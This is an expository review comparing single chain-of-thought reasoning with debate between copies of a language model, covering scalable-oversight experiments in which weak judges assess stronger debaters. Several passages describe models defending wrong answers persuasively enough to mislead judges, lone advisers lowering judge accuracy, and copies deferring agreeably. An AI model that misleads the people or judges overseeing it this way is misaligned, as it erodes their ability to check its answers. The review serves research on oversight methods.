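# Chain of thought compared with self-debate: how language models update beliefs when they reason alone or argue with a copy of themselves

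## Reasoning alone and arguing with a copy

A large language model can work towards an answer in one run of written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Alternatively, two copies of the model can argue for opposite answers, and a reader then decides between them. Both methods produce extra text before settling on an answer, and both can change the answer the model would have given straight away. They may have different effects, because a chain of thought may only add reasons for whatever answer came first, while a debate also includes the case for the other answer.

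Researchers compare the two methods by how often the final answer is right and by how the model's stated probability changes along the way. Most of the evidence on how beliefs change comes from one direct comparison. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with both methods on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about academic papers. The models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

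### Why two runs of one model differ

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so a single different word early on can change the rest of the passage. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a 2025 paper, points out that the same model can therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions at any temperature above zero.

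Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each question of a multiple-choice test to the same model ten times and counted the model as consistent on a question if at least nine replies agreed. Llama-3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, was consistent on 53% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 11% at 1.0. A 70-billion-parameter model of the same family was consistent on 98% and 94%. The small model's total score hardly changed from one repetition to the next, even though its answers to many individual questions did. This matters when comparing two methods by running each of them once, because a stable average doesn't mean that the individual answers are stable.

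Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sampling 1,000 replies to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happens because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds up rounded numbers, and a tiny difference in the sums can change which token scores highest. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of graphics processors can also alter the output. Some commercial models do not offer the temperature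 setting, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them.

### Chain of thought

In 2022 a common way to question a model was to show it a few solved examples and have it answer the next question directly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps to the examples. It defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. With no steps in the examples, the model answered 27. When the examples included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Solved examples soon turned out to be unnecessary, because an instruction such as "Let's think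 step by step" is enough (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023). The comparison by He and colleagues used the same sentence.

The effect follows from the way models sample text. Without a chain, a model draws its answer *y* from a distribution that depends only on the question *x*. With a chain, it first draws the steps *z*, then draws *y* from a distribution that depends on both *x* and *z* (notation from Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*). Wei and colleagues tested whether the answer benefits from the steps. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, to see whether the extra computation alone helped. In another, it wrote the reasoning only after the answer. Neither version did noticeably better than answering directly.

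A chain of thought is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. They left open how much a chain reveals about the computation behind an answer. Their models are long obsolete, but the distinction between sound reasoning and a correct result still applies.

### What a copy is

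A copy, or clone, of a model is another run of the same parameters. Li and colleagues write this as *A*(·) = *M*(*π*, ·), where *M* is the model, *π* is the instruction that gives the copy its role, and the dot stands for the rest of the copy's input. Two copies can differ only in their instructions, the parts of the conversation they receive, and random sampling. They share training and knowledge, so if the parameters hold a wrong date for an event, both copies have the wrong date. However, an opposing instruction can lead a copy to raise considerations that the model would not have written while reasoning toward its first answer. This is the main reason to expect a debate with a clone to help.

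Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, show that two debaters need to differ very little. They gave both debaters nearly identical prompts, which set out the rules, the answer to defend and the transcript so far. Each debater saw its own arguments first in the transcript and had a private scratchpad for a chain of thought. Because debaters also reason step by step, the comparison with a single chain is about what the opposing copy adds.

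### Two procedures called debate

In a two-sided debate, the speakers defend opposite answers, and a human or machine judge reads their arguments and decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this design. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human picks the winner. Each agent's only aim is to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply until it reaches a point that the human can judge.

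Irving et al. proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Later experiments often just instruct already trained models to debate. They also tend to assign the sides in advance, whereas Irving et al. let the agents choose their own answers, which may be the same. Khan et al. gave one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect answer to questions about a short story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time, with at most 150 words per argument. He et al. cite this protocol for their own debates, in which two clones argue opposing positions to a less informed observer.

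In multi-agent debate, copies of a model exchange answers without assigned sides or a judge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies answer a question independently, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own. The exchange could repeat over several rounds, but most of their tests used three copies and two rounds. The copies usually converge on one answer. If they don't, the experimenter can take the most common one.

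Papers often call both two-sided and multi-agent debate "debate", though Li and colleagues call the first "adversarial" and the second "interactive". The difference affects how to interpret a result, because a copy is supposed to drop its answer for a better one in a multi-agent debate but isn't allowed to in a two-sided debate.

### One question, three ways

Du and colleagues print a transcript in which two copies of a model work on a school arithmetic problem. The copies have to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

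A single chain of thought can solve this problem in three steps: 175 − 35 = 140 rubies, 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, and 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. One of the two copies gave exactly this solution as its opening answer. The other set up the equation wrongly, tried a few numbers and arrived at 225. Because both copies had the same question and the same parameters, a single run of the model could have produced either answer.

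In the multi-agent debate, each copy saw the other's solution. The copy with 225 corrected the number of rubies to 140 but also subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 245 emeralds and a total of 560. The other copy stayed at 595. After one more exchange, both gave 595, the right answer. The mistaken copy's final message contains only agreement and no new calculation, so we can't tell from the transcript whether it corrected its error or merely deferred. Du and colleagues found their copies rather "agreeable" in general and suspected that training on human feedback caused this.

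In a hypothetical two-sided debate, each copy would start with an assigned answer, say 595 for one and 560 for the other. The copy with 560 would have to argue that there are 245 emeralds. Its opponent would reply that 35 is the difference between the numbers of rubies and diamonds, and that the number of emeralds is twice 140. The copy with 560 could not concede, however good the reply. A judge would read both cases and choose an answer.

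### Beliefs before and after reasoning

The questions that He and colleagues used are harder for a model to settle than the sum of the gems, which anyone can check. The forecasting questions concern events whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers, but the researchers could check the forecasts. The disputed opinions have no agreed answer. For both kinds of question, the useful output is a probability, and the researchers study how it changes.

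"Belief" here means expressed belief, the probability that a model's written output conveys, whatever its internal state. He et al. acknowledge that they use the word loosely, and they set aside whether models hold beliefs as people do. They had a separate model read the reasoning and assign the answer a probability after each step. They call this model a judge, but "belief rater" is a clearer name, because a debate has its own judge. They preferred this method because models' own confidence reports are often unreliable and because users respond to what a model writes. In a debate, the instructions fix each debater's side, so its speeches are a poor guide to any belief of its own. The probability there describes how likely the answer looks to an outside reader of the transcript so far.

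The prior is the belief at the start of a stretch of reasoning, and the posterior is the belief at its end. Suppose a model considers whether a parliament will pass a certain bill this year. Its opening sentences convey a probability of 0.6, a paragraph on the government's majority raises this to 0.7, and the conclusion conveys 0.8. Over the whole chain, the prior is 0.6, the posterior is 0.8 and the belief update is +0.2. For the last step alone, the prior is 0.7 and the update is +0.1. In textbook statistics, new evidence arrives between the prior and the posterior, but here the model looks nothing up and its belief changes only through its own further writing.

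The Brier score measures how accurate probability forecasts were once the outcomes are known. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first happens. The differences are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the mean of the squares is about 0.16. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, which He and colleagues treat as random guessing.

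The same reasoning can make a forecast better or worse, depending on the outcome. If parliament passes the bill, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the squared gap between forecast and outcome from 0.16 to 0.04. If parliament rejects it, the same move raises the gap from 0.36 to 0.64. A small gap doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, because a model that always pushes its first guess further in the same direction will score well wherever that guess was right. He and colleagues point out that on a single question, this habit is hard to distinguish from a sound response to good arguments. Over hundreds of questions it can be detected, because the prior then predicts which way the belief will move. Their Martingale Score measures this predictability without needing outcomes, so it also applies to disputes about values that no event will settle.

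## What the opposing side is meant to expose, and whether judges benefit

A second copy that argues the other side could improve the model's own reasoning. It could also help a reader who knows less than the model by pointing out false claims the reader would otherwise accept. One benefit can occur without the other, since a debate may teach a reader a lot even if the model already knew everything in it.

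Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that debate helps the model doing the reasoning. They noticed that once a model had become confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produced no new ideas, even when the answer was wrong, a problem they called "degeneration of thought". This fits the way models write, since a page of reasons for one answer makes another such reason more likely. To counter this, they had models argue against each other while a judge ran the debate and settled on a final answer.

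Irving and colleagues designed debate to help the judge. A debater that makes a false claim gives its opponent a way to win, so honesty should be the better strategy, provided that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the game-theoretic hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning any state in which neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. They add that the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's decisions, a step that most experiments skip.

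Both benefits depend on assumptions that experiments can test. The second copy must be able to build a strong case for the other answer, and must do so when told to argue that side. The two copies must not share the mistake that the debate is meant to expose. For the reader to benefit, refuting a false claim must also be easier than defending it, and the reader must be able to recognise a sound rebuttal.

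### Getting a copy to argue the other side

Khan and colleagues found that models assigned the wrong answer in a debate often conceded. The researchers reduced these concessions by rewording the instructions and choosing wrong answers that were plausible enough to defend.

Stronger debaters still need precautions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments. They expected that models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, so they required each debater to argue from a fixed general view of the topic. In a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, the debater assigned the false statement had to argue throughout as if such aircraft had never existed.

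An opponent that keeps to its side can still argue badly, and a copy may argue less well against its own opinion. Khan et al. read every debate in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had picked poor quotations from the story even though it had the full text.

Researchers can let the second copy decide whether to object instead of assigning it a side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. When the critic was wrong, it had usually approved a bad solution rather than raised an unfounded objection to a good one. An assigned opponent would have objected in both cases. Assigning a side therefore ensures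 that the judge hears an objection, but the judge learns nothing from the fact that the opponent objects, so the result depends on how good the objection is and whether the judge can tell.

### When both copies make the same mistake

Two copies have the same parameters, so they may misunderstand a question in the same way. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analysed this mathematically for multi-agent debate. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea from the question, which they call a latent concept, and then writes an answer that fits it. Let *θ* be a concept, *x* the question, and *z*₁ to *zₙ* the answers that all *n* copies gave in the previous round. After reading those answers, a copy's belief in *θ* is proportional to

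P(*θ*) × P(*x* | *θ*) × P(*z*₁ | *θ*) × … × P(*zₙ* | *θ*),

where every probability is the model's own. The first two factors are what the model would use if it worked alone. The remaining factors are the pull of the previous answers.

An invented example shows what this pull can do. Suppose a question has a right reading and a wrong one, and the model, given only the question, assigns the wrong one a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that an answer is twice as probable under the reading it fits as under the other. If two of three copies give the wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the odds for the wrong reading become 1.5 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 3, a probability of 0.75. If all three then give the wrong answer, the odds become 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, a probability of about 0.92. The probability rises without any new information about the question. The formula treats each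 answer as separate evidence even when all the answers come from the same parameters, so it counts the same mistake several times.

Estornell and Liu prove that when identical copies of a model debate, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of copies grows. By their definition, a model has a misconception when it rates a false concept as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the questions the true concept generates. As more copies share a misconception, the expected proportion of correct answers at the end of the debate falls. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding other models would help much, because different models are trained on much of the same text.

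These proofs don't settle what happens when two copies must disagree. The first describes the outcome as the number of copies becomes very large, and a two-sided debate prevents the copies from converging. The factor of two in the example is also arbitrary, so an argument that exposes an error could count for far more than a bare answer. But one of the copies has to find that argument, and neither can if both lack the fact it depends on.

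Many mistakes are slips that a second run can catch. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested as debaters solved 60–74% of the problems on their own, but they were right 76–91% of the time when judging whether a given solution was correct. A yes-or-no question is easier to guess, but a model that approved every solution would have scored only about as well as its solve rate, so the models did catch real errors.

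Shared parameters can also be a problem among judges. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven model judges and instructed some to start from a true general belief about the topic and the others from a false one. The judges read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer in 16.5% of cases, while minority judges with the false belief adopted the right answer in only 8.6%. In panels of seven that mixed models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic profile, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

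### When only the debaters can read the text

Kenton et al. recount that early debates between people, lasting one or two turns, did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. Longer debates between skilled people later did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan et al. then found that debates between models clearly improved accuracy on their questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read.

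The researchers compared debate with a judge who answered without help and with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The adviser argued for the right answer in half of the runs and the wrong answer in the rest, and the judge didn't know which. For both debate and consultancy, the researchers sampled 16 versions of each argument from GPT-4-Turbo and kept the most persuasive one.

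Model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time without help, 54% with an adviser and 76% after a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same three conditions. The human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, discarding judgements with confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. Model judges were overconfident, preferred longer arguments, and sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was switched.

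Khan et al. also tested whether the truth is easier to defend. They built 20 debaters from four models, using different ways of selecting or revising arguments, and ran a tournament among them. They rated each debater's skill from its wins and losses, using the Elo system from chess. Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. But when a single adviser argued without an opponent, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate.

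This supports Irving and colleagues' assumption, but much of the advantage may have come from the story rather than the exchange of arguments. A software tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Model judges did better when they saw only quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together, and they did worse with arguments alone. The arguments seem to have helped the debater with the wrong answer more than its opponent. Model judges also reached their best accuracy after one or two rounds, and the first round contained no replies because both debaters wrote at the same time. So the experiment shows that a judge benefits from quotations chosen by two opposing sides, but it is weaker evidence for the value of rebuttals.

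### When the judge sees everything the debaters see

If debate only passes on hidden information, it should stop helping when the judge has that information too. Kenton et al. tested this by comparing debate with a single adviser and with the judge's direct answer on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Three were reading tasks in which the judge couldn't see the article. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one combined text and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the adviser, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

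Judges did better with debate than with an adviser across the tasks, but as Kenton and colleagues point out, an adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. A judge answering directly is harder to beat. On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse after a debate than when it answered directly. Because it played both debaters and the judge, this condition is the closest to a model settling a question by arguing with itself.

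All the debaters still won more often with the right answer than with the wrong one on these tasks. In the short-story experiment, this advantage grew with the debater's skill, but it did not clearly do so on questions with nothing hidden.

Transcripts of failed debates suggest that judges often don't benefit from the opposing side's arguments. Kenton et al. read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were on logic puzzles and 12 on questions that invite common misconceptions. On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 failures came from the judge's own errors in logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge ignored it. Six of the other 12 questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that supported it.

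Telling the judge to write a chain of thought before its verdict either made no clear difference or reduced accuracy. Kenton et al. suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning they were given.

In a fairer version of the test, the adviser defended the answer that the model itself would have given. The matching version of debate gave one debater that answer and its opponent the other. This setup resembles ordinary use, where a model explains what it thinks is right and may be mistaken. Judges accepted the lone adviser's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debates, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected right answers a little more often. Whether debate helps overall therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88% of the reading questions,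 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images, so on most questions the opponent was arguing for the wrong answer.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in these experiments had little reason to care about the answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half of whom agreed with the scientific mainstream about COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The participants judged the truth of claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. They answered before any help and again after three rounds with either two debaters or a single adviser. GPT-4o played all the speakers and had reference sources to cite, so the judges could also learn new facts from it.

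Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with an adviser. Participants with mainstream views gained 6.9 points with debate and lost 7.5 points with an adviser. The paper's summary reports a 15.2% improvement from debate for this group, but that figure is the gap between their final scores under the two methods. Sceptical participants improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

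The adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had been right. Only 49.3% of those judges kept the right answer. Judges' final confidence was also less accurate after sessions with an adviser than after debates. The Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 with an adviser, and the adviser score is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Carro et al. ran a similar comparison with newer debaters and 507 human participants. Each person in the debate condition chose between two statements about a technical subject, read one debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who talked to a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

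The increase after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give, even though about half of each group started with the correct general belief. Part of that low start may have been chance, and scores would then tend to rise on a second attempt whatever the debate contained. With five conditions and about 100 people in each, a final score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Two further groups read a debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate, but neither increase was significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Since all three groups improved, debate probably helps people on such questions, but it is uncertain how much.

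The results were different for model judges. The table shows their accuracy on the same questions when they had no instructions about what to believe. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the debate had no effect.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
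| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answered most of the questions correctly on its own but switched to wrong answers after reading the debates. Carro et al. suggest that these judges had little to gain because the facts were probably in their training data, unlike judges who haven't read the short story being debated. They also suspect that a judge can be too weak to follow the debaters or too similar to them to benefit, but their experiment didn't directly vary the gap between judge and debaters.

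In another test, they instructed each model judge to start from either a true or a false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4, the debates moved both groups further in the direction they already leaned. Judges with the true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4% correct, and judges with the false belief went from 13.1% to 8.1%. This looks like belief entrenchment, even though the judges had just seen both sides argued. But the same debates raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% correct when it started from the false belief. Judges were also told to answer from their assigned point of view but to change it if they found strong reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may simply have been following the instruction to answer from that view.

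Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result with model judges. GPT-4o reached 69.8% after debates with no special instructions, about the same as people. It reached 78.5% when its instructions included a human participant's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, which the debaters also knew. But Carro and colleagues' judges with assigned beliefs did not outperform people, so this kind of role-play doesn't reliably make a better judge.

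### One critique instead of a debate

Elasky et al. studied when debate helps a model judge. Their judges saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In the debate, the copy that had written the solution defended it, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. In the comparison, the first copy defended its solution alone. Neither copy had to argue for something it considered false, so the lone adviser was a stronger baseline than an adviser assigned a side at random.

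The judges were scored with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of cases deserving that verdict that received it. A judge that approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are good.

The critic helped in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 rose by 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, and by 15.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. With two sizes of Qwen3.5, the gain was 14.0 points under one set of instructions for the judge and 7.3 under a simpler set. Most of the improvement came from catching bad solutions. Judges in the three pairs that improved approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often, while their rate of rejecting right answers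 barely changed.

In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the two pairs that didn't benefit, a smaller version of the open model gpt-oss judged a larger one. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, this judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the speakers had said. Both unsuccessful pairs lacked a better critic and a judge that checked its claims, so the experiment can't show whether one of these would have been enough. Five pairs are also a small sample for a general rule.

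Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the pairs that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had also found that extra rounds didn't help. This is a problem for Irving and colleagues' original argument, which relied on a chain of objections and replies to narrow a dispute to something the judge could check. So far, the benefit seems to come simply from hearing an objection. However, the debaters in these experiments had no training in debate, and trained ones might make better use of the later rounds.

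### What a single chain of thought would have scored

None of these five experiments included a plain chain of thought from the debating model among its main comparisons. In Khan et al. and Kenton et al., the debaters wrote out reasoning that the judge never saw. The judges that answered without help were weaker models, models without the text, or people, except when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged its own debates. In that case, the standard instructions asked for an answer with no written steps. Elasky et al. had the debating models solve the problems alone, but used the results to describe how hard the tasks were.

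An adviser who defends the model's own answer is the closest substitute for a single chain of thought, which also tends to argue for the answer the model prefers. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. both found that judges were better at rejecting the model's wrong answers when an opponent argued against them. This is the best evidence that a debate could give a reader something that a single chain would not.

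The debate doesn't necessarily give a better answer than the model could have given alone. In the short-story experiment, a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the same kind of judge after a debate. In the three pairs that benefited from a critic, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a person who trusted the critic could have used its verdict and skipped the judge. Researchers study debate for cases where the reader lacks that trust. A direct test would give two groups of judges the same questions, showing one group the strong model's chain of thought and the other a debate of the same length between two copies of that model.

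## Setting up the two methods for a fair comparison

A debate usually has more text and longer instructions than a chain of thought, and its reader sees one side before the other. Any of these differences can change the reader's belief, so an experimenter has to match or balance them before attributing a difference in results to the exchange of arguments.

### Choosing the questions

He and colleagues ruled out questions that a model could answer from memory and looked for ones that involved evidence that could change a belief. For decisions about academic papers, the prompt contained the reviews and the researchers' replies, which gave the model conflicting evidence. The disputed opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict events.

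Forecasting questions go out of date as models are trained on newer data. A model trained up to August 2024 has to forecast the result of the 2024 US election, but one trained on data from after the election can recall it, so anyone repeating the comparison on current models needs new questions. The belief rater and any judge must also have no information about the outcomes, or their ratings may move towards the right answer regardless of the reasoning.

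In a study of belief change, it is better to keep questions on which the model has no stable opinion and record the prior. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each, and then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent under rewording, which left 145. This suited their aim of comparing arguments for and against a model's settled views. In a study of belief change, the same filter would remove many of the questions on which reasoning could change the model's beliefs most.

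### Writing matching prompts

He et al.'s chain-of-thought prompt contains the question, an instruction to think step by step, and a rule that an empty line must separate the steps. A debate prompt also needs a side to defend, the rules of the debate and the transcript. Everything else should be the same in both prompts, including the background text, the date, the definitions of "yes" and "no", and any request for evidence or brevity. If only the debaters have to cite evidence, the experiment partly tests the effect of asking for evidence.

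It matters most that both methods get the same background text. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing groups of models with single ones, proves that if the copies have no relevant evidence beyond what they all share, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Discussion can still help, because a model rarely makes full use of a text on the first attempt, but a longer chain of thought might help in the same way. If the debaters have different documents, or can search the web when the single chain can't, the debate has an advantage that doesn't come from arguing.

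Instructions about tone can also change the result. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) formed teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, which discussed multiple-choice questions and then voted. When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be agreeable lowered the team's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and telling it to be disagreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points. The two debaters' prompts should therefore differ only in the answer they assign. Any general instruction should apply to both methods, as it did in He and colleagues' experiment.

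Both methods should also use the same temperature. He et al. used 0.1 for every tested model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. Repeated runs are similar at a temperature this low, so an experimenter who wants several independent chains as a baseline will probably need a higher one for both methods.

### Assigning the sides

In some debates, Carro et al. let a model choose its side after showing it a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. The models often chose the side the judge was likely to favor. Without the description, they rarely departed from their earlier view. Letting two copies of a model choose raises another problem, because both will usually choose the same side. Assigning the sides solves this, but one copy must then argue against the side both would have chosen.

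This could bias the result. In the same experiment, which mostly concerned debates between different models, all four debaters were more persuasive when their side matched their earlier opinion. If the same is true of copies, the model will argue more persuasively for the answer it already favours, and the debate will tend to push a reader further towards the prior. That would look like belief entrenchment even if the reader weighed both speeches fairly.

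In a self-debate, swapping sides doesn't remove the disadvantage of arguing against the model's own opinion. When two different models debate, having each defend both answers cancels any difference in skill. Two copies of one model are interchangeable, so a swap changes only the order and the labels, and one copy still has to argue against its own view. The experimenter can record the model's opinion beforehand and measure how much each side's case, read alone, changes a reader's opinion. The size of the disadvantage is uncertain. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant, even though they had won fewer debates.

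### Speaking order

If speeches alternate, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and has the last word. Carro and colleagues ran debates in this format between all six pairs of their four models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than it would have with an unbiased judge.

In discussions without a judge, the first speaker may have the advantage. When Xu and colleagues had the stronger model speak before the two weaker copies, its original answer prevailed in 79.8% of disagreements, compared with 58.8% when it spoke last. The models' accuracy as a team was 68.8% and 66.4% respectively. Later speakers in a discussion form their answers after reading the earlier ones, whereas a judge reads a finished transcript, which may explain the difference. The effect of order also depends on the models. In *Interaction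 Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Claude and GPT took turns giving a moral verdict, and nearly 90% of debates ended after one round when Claude went first, but only 40% did when GPT went first. Because the direction of the effect is hard to predict, every question needs to be run in both orders.

Order effects can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Whichever partisan spoke first shifted all three agents' attitudes towards its side in the opening rounds, but the difference had mostly gone by the closing remarks. A study that measures belief after every speech may therefore detect more of the order effect than one that measures only the final belief.

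Simultaneous speeches are easier to balance than alternating ones. Both copies write before either sees the other's speech for that round, so the experimenter can show a judge the same transcript twice, swapping the order of the two speeches in each round the second time. Alternating speeches can't be swapped this way because the judge would read a reply before the speech it answers, so the experimenter has to run a new debate with the other side opening. In their later work with human judges, Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous speeches to avoid advantages from speaking order. However, every reply then comes a round late. This delay matters little for most comparisons, but researchers studying rebuttals might prefer alternating speeches, even though they require a second debate.

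### Rounds, transcripts and private notes

Debates commonly run for three rounds. Xu et al. chose four because agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by then in a pilot. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that a fixed number of rounds can end a discussion too early or waste computation after the speakers have agreed. They instead estimate how accuracy is distributed across a group of model judges and stop when this distribution has barely changed for two rounds. A similar rule based on beliefs would be a poor choice here, because the length of each debate would depend on the belief changes that the experiment measures. It is better to fix the number of rounds in advance and record the belief after each one.

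The experimenter must also decide how much of the transcript each copy sees. In the adversarial debate that Li and colleagues define, each speaker responds to the opponent's latest message. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) gave both debaters all the speeches from earlier rounds. The full transcript uses more tokens, but a copy that can't see its own earlier speeches may repeat them.

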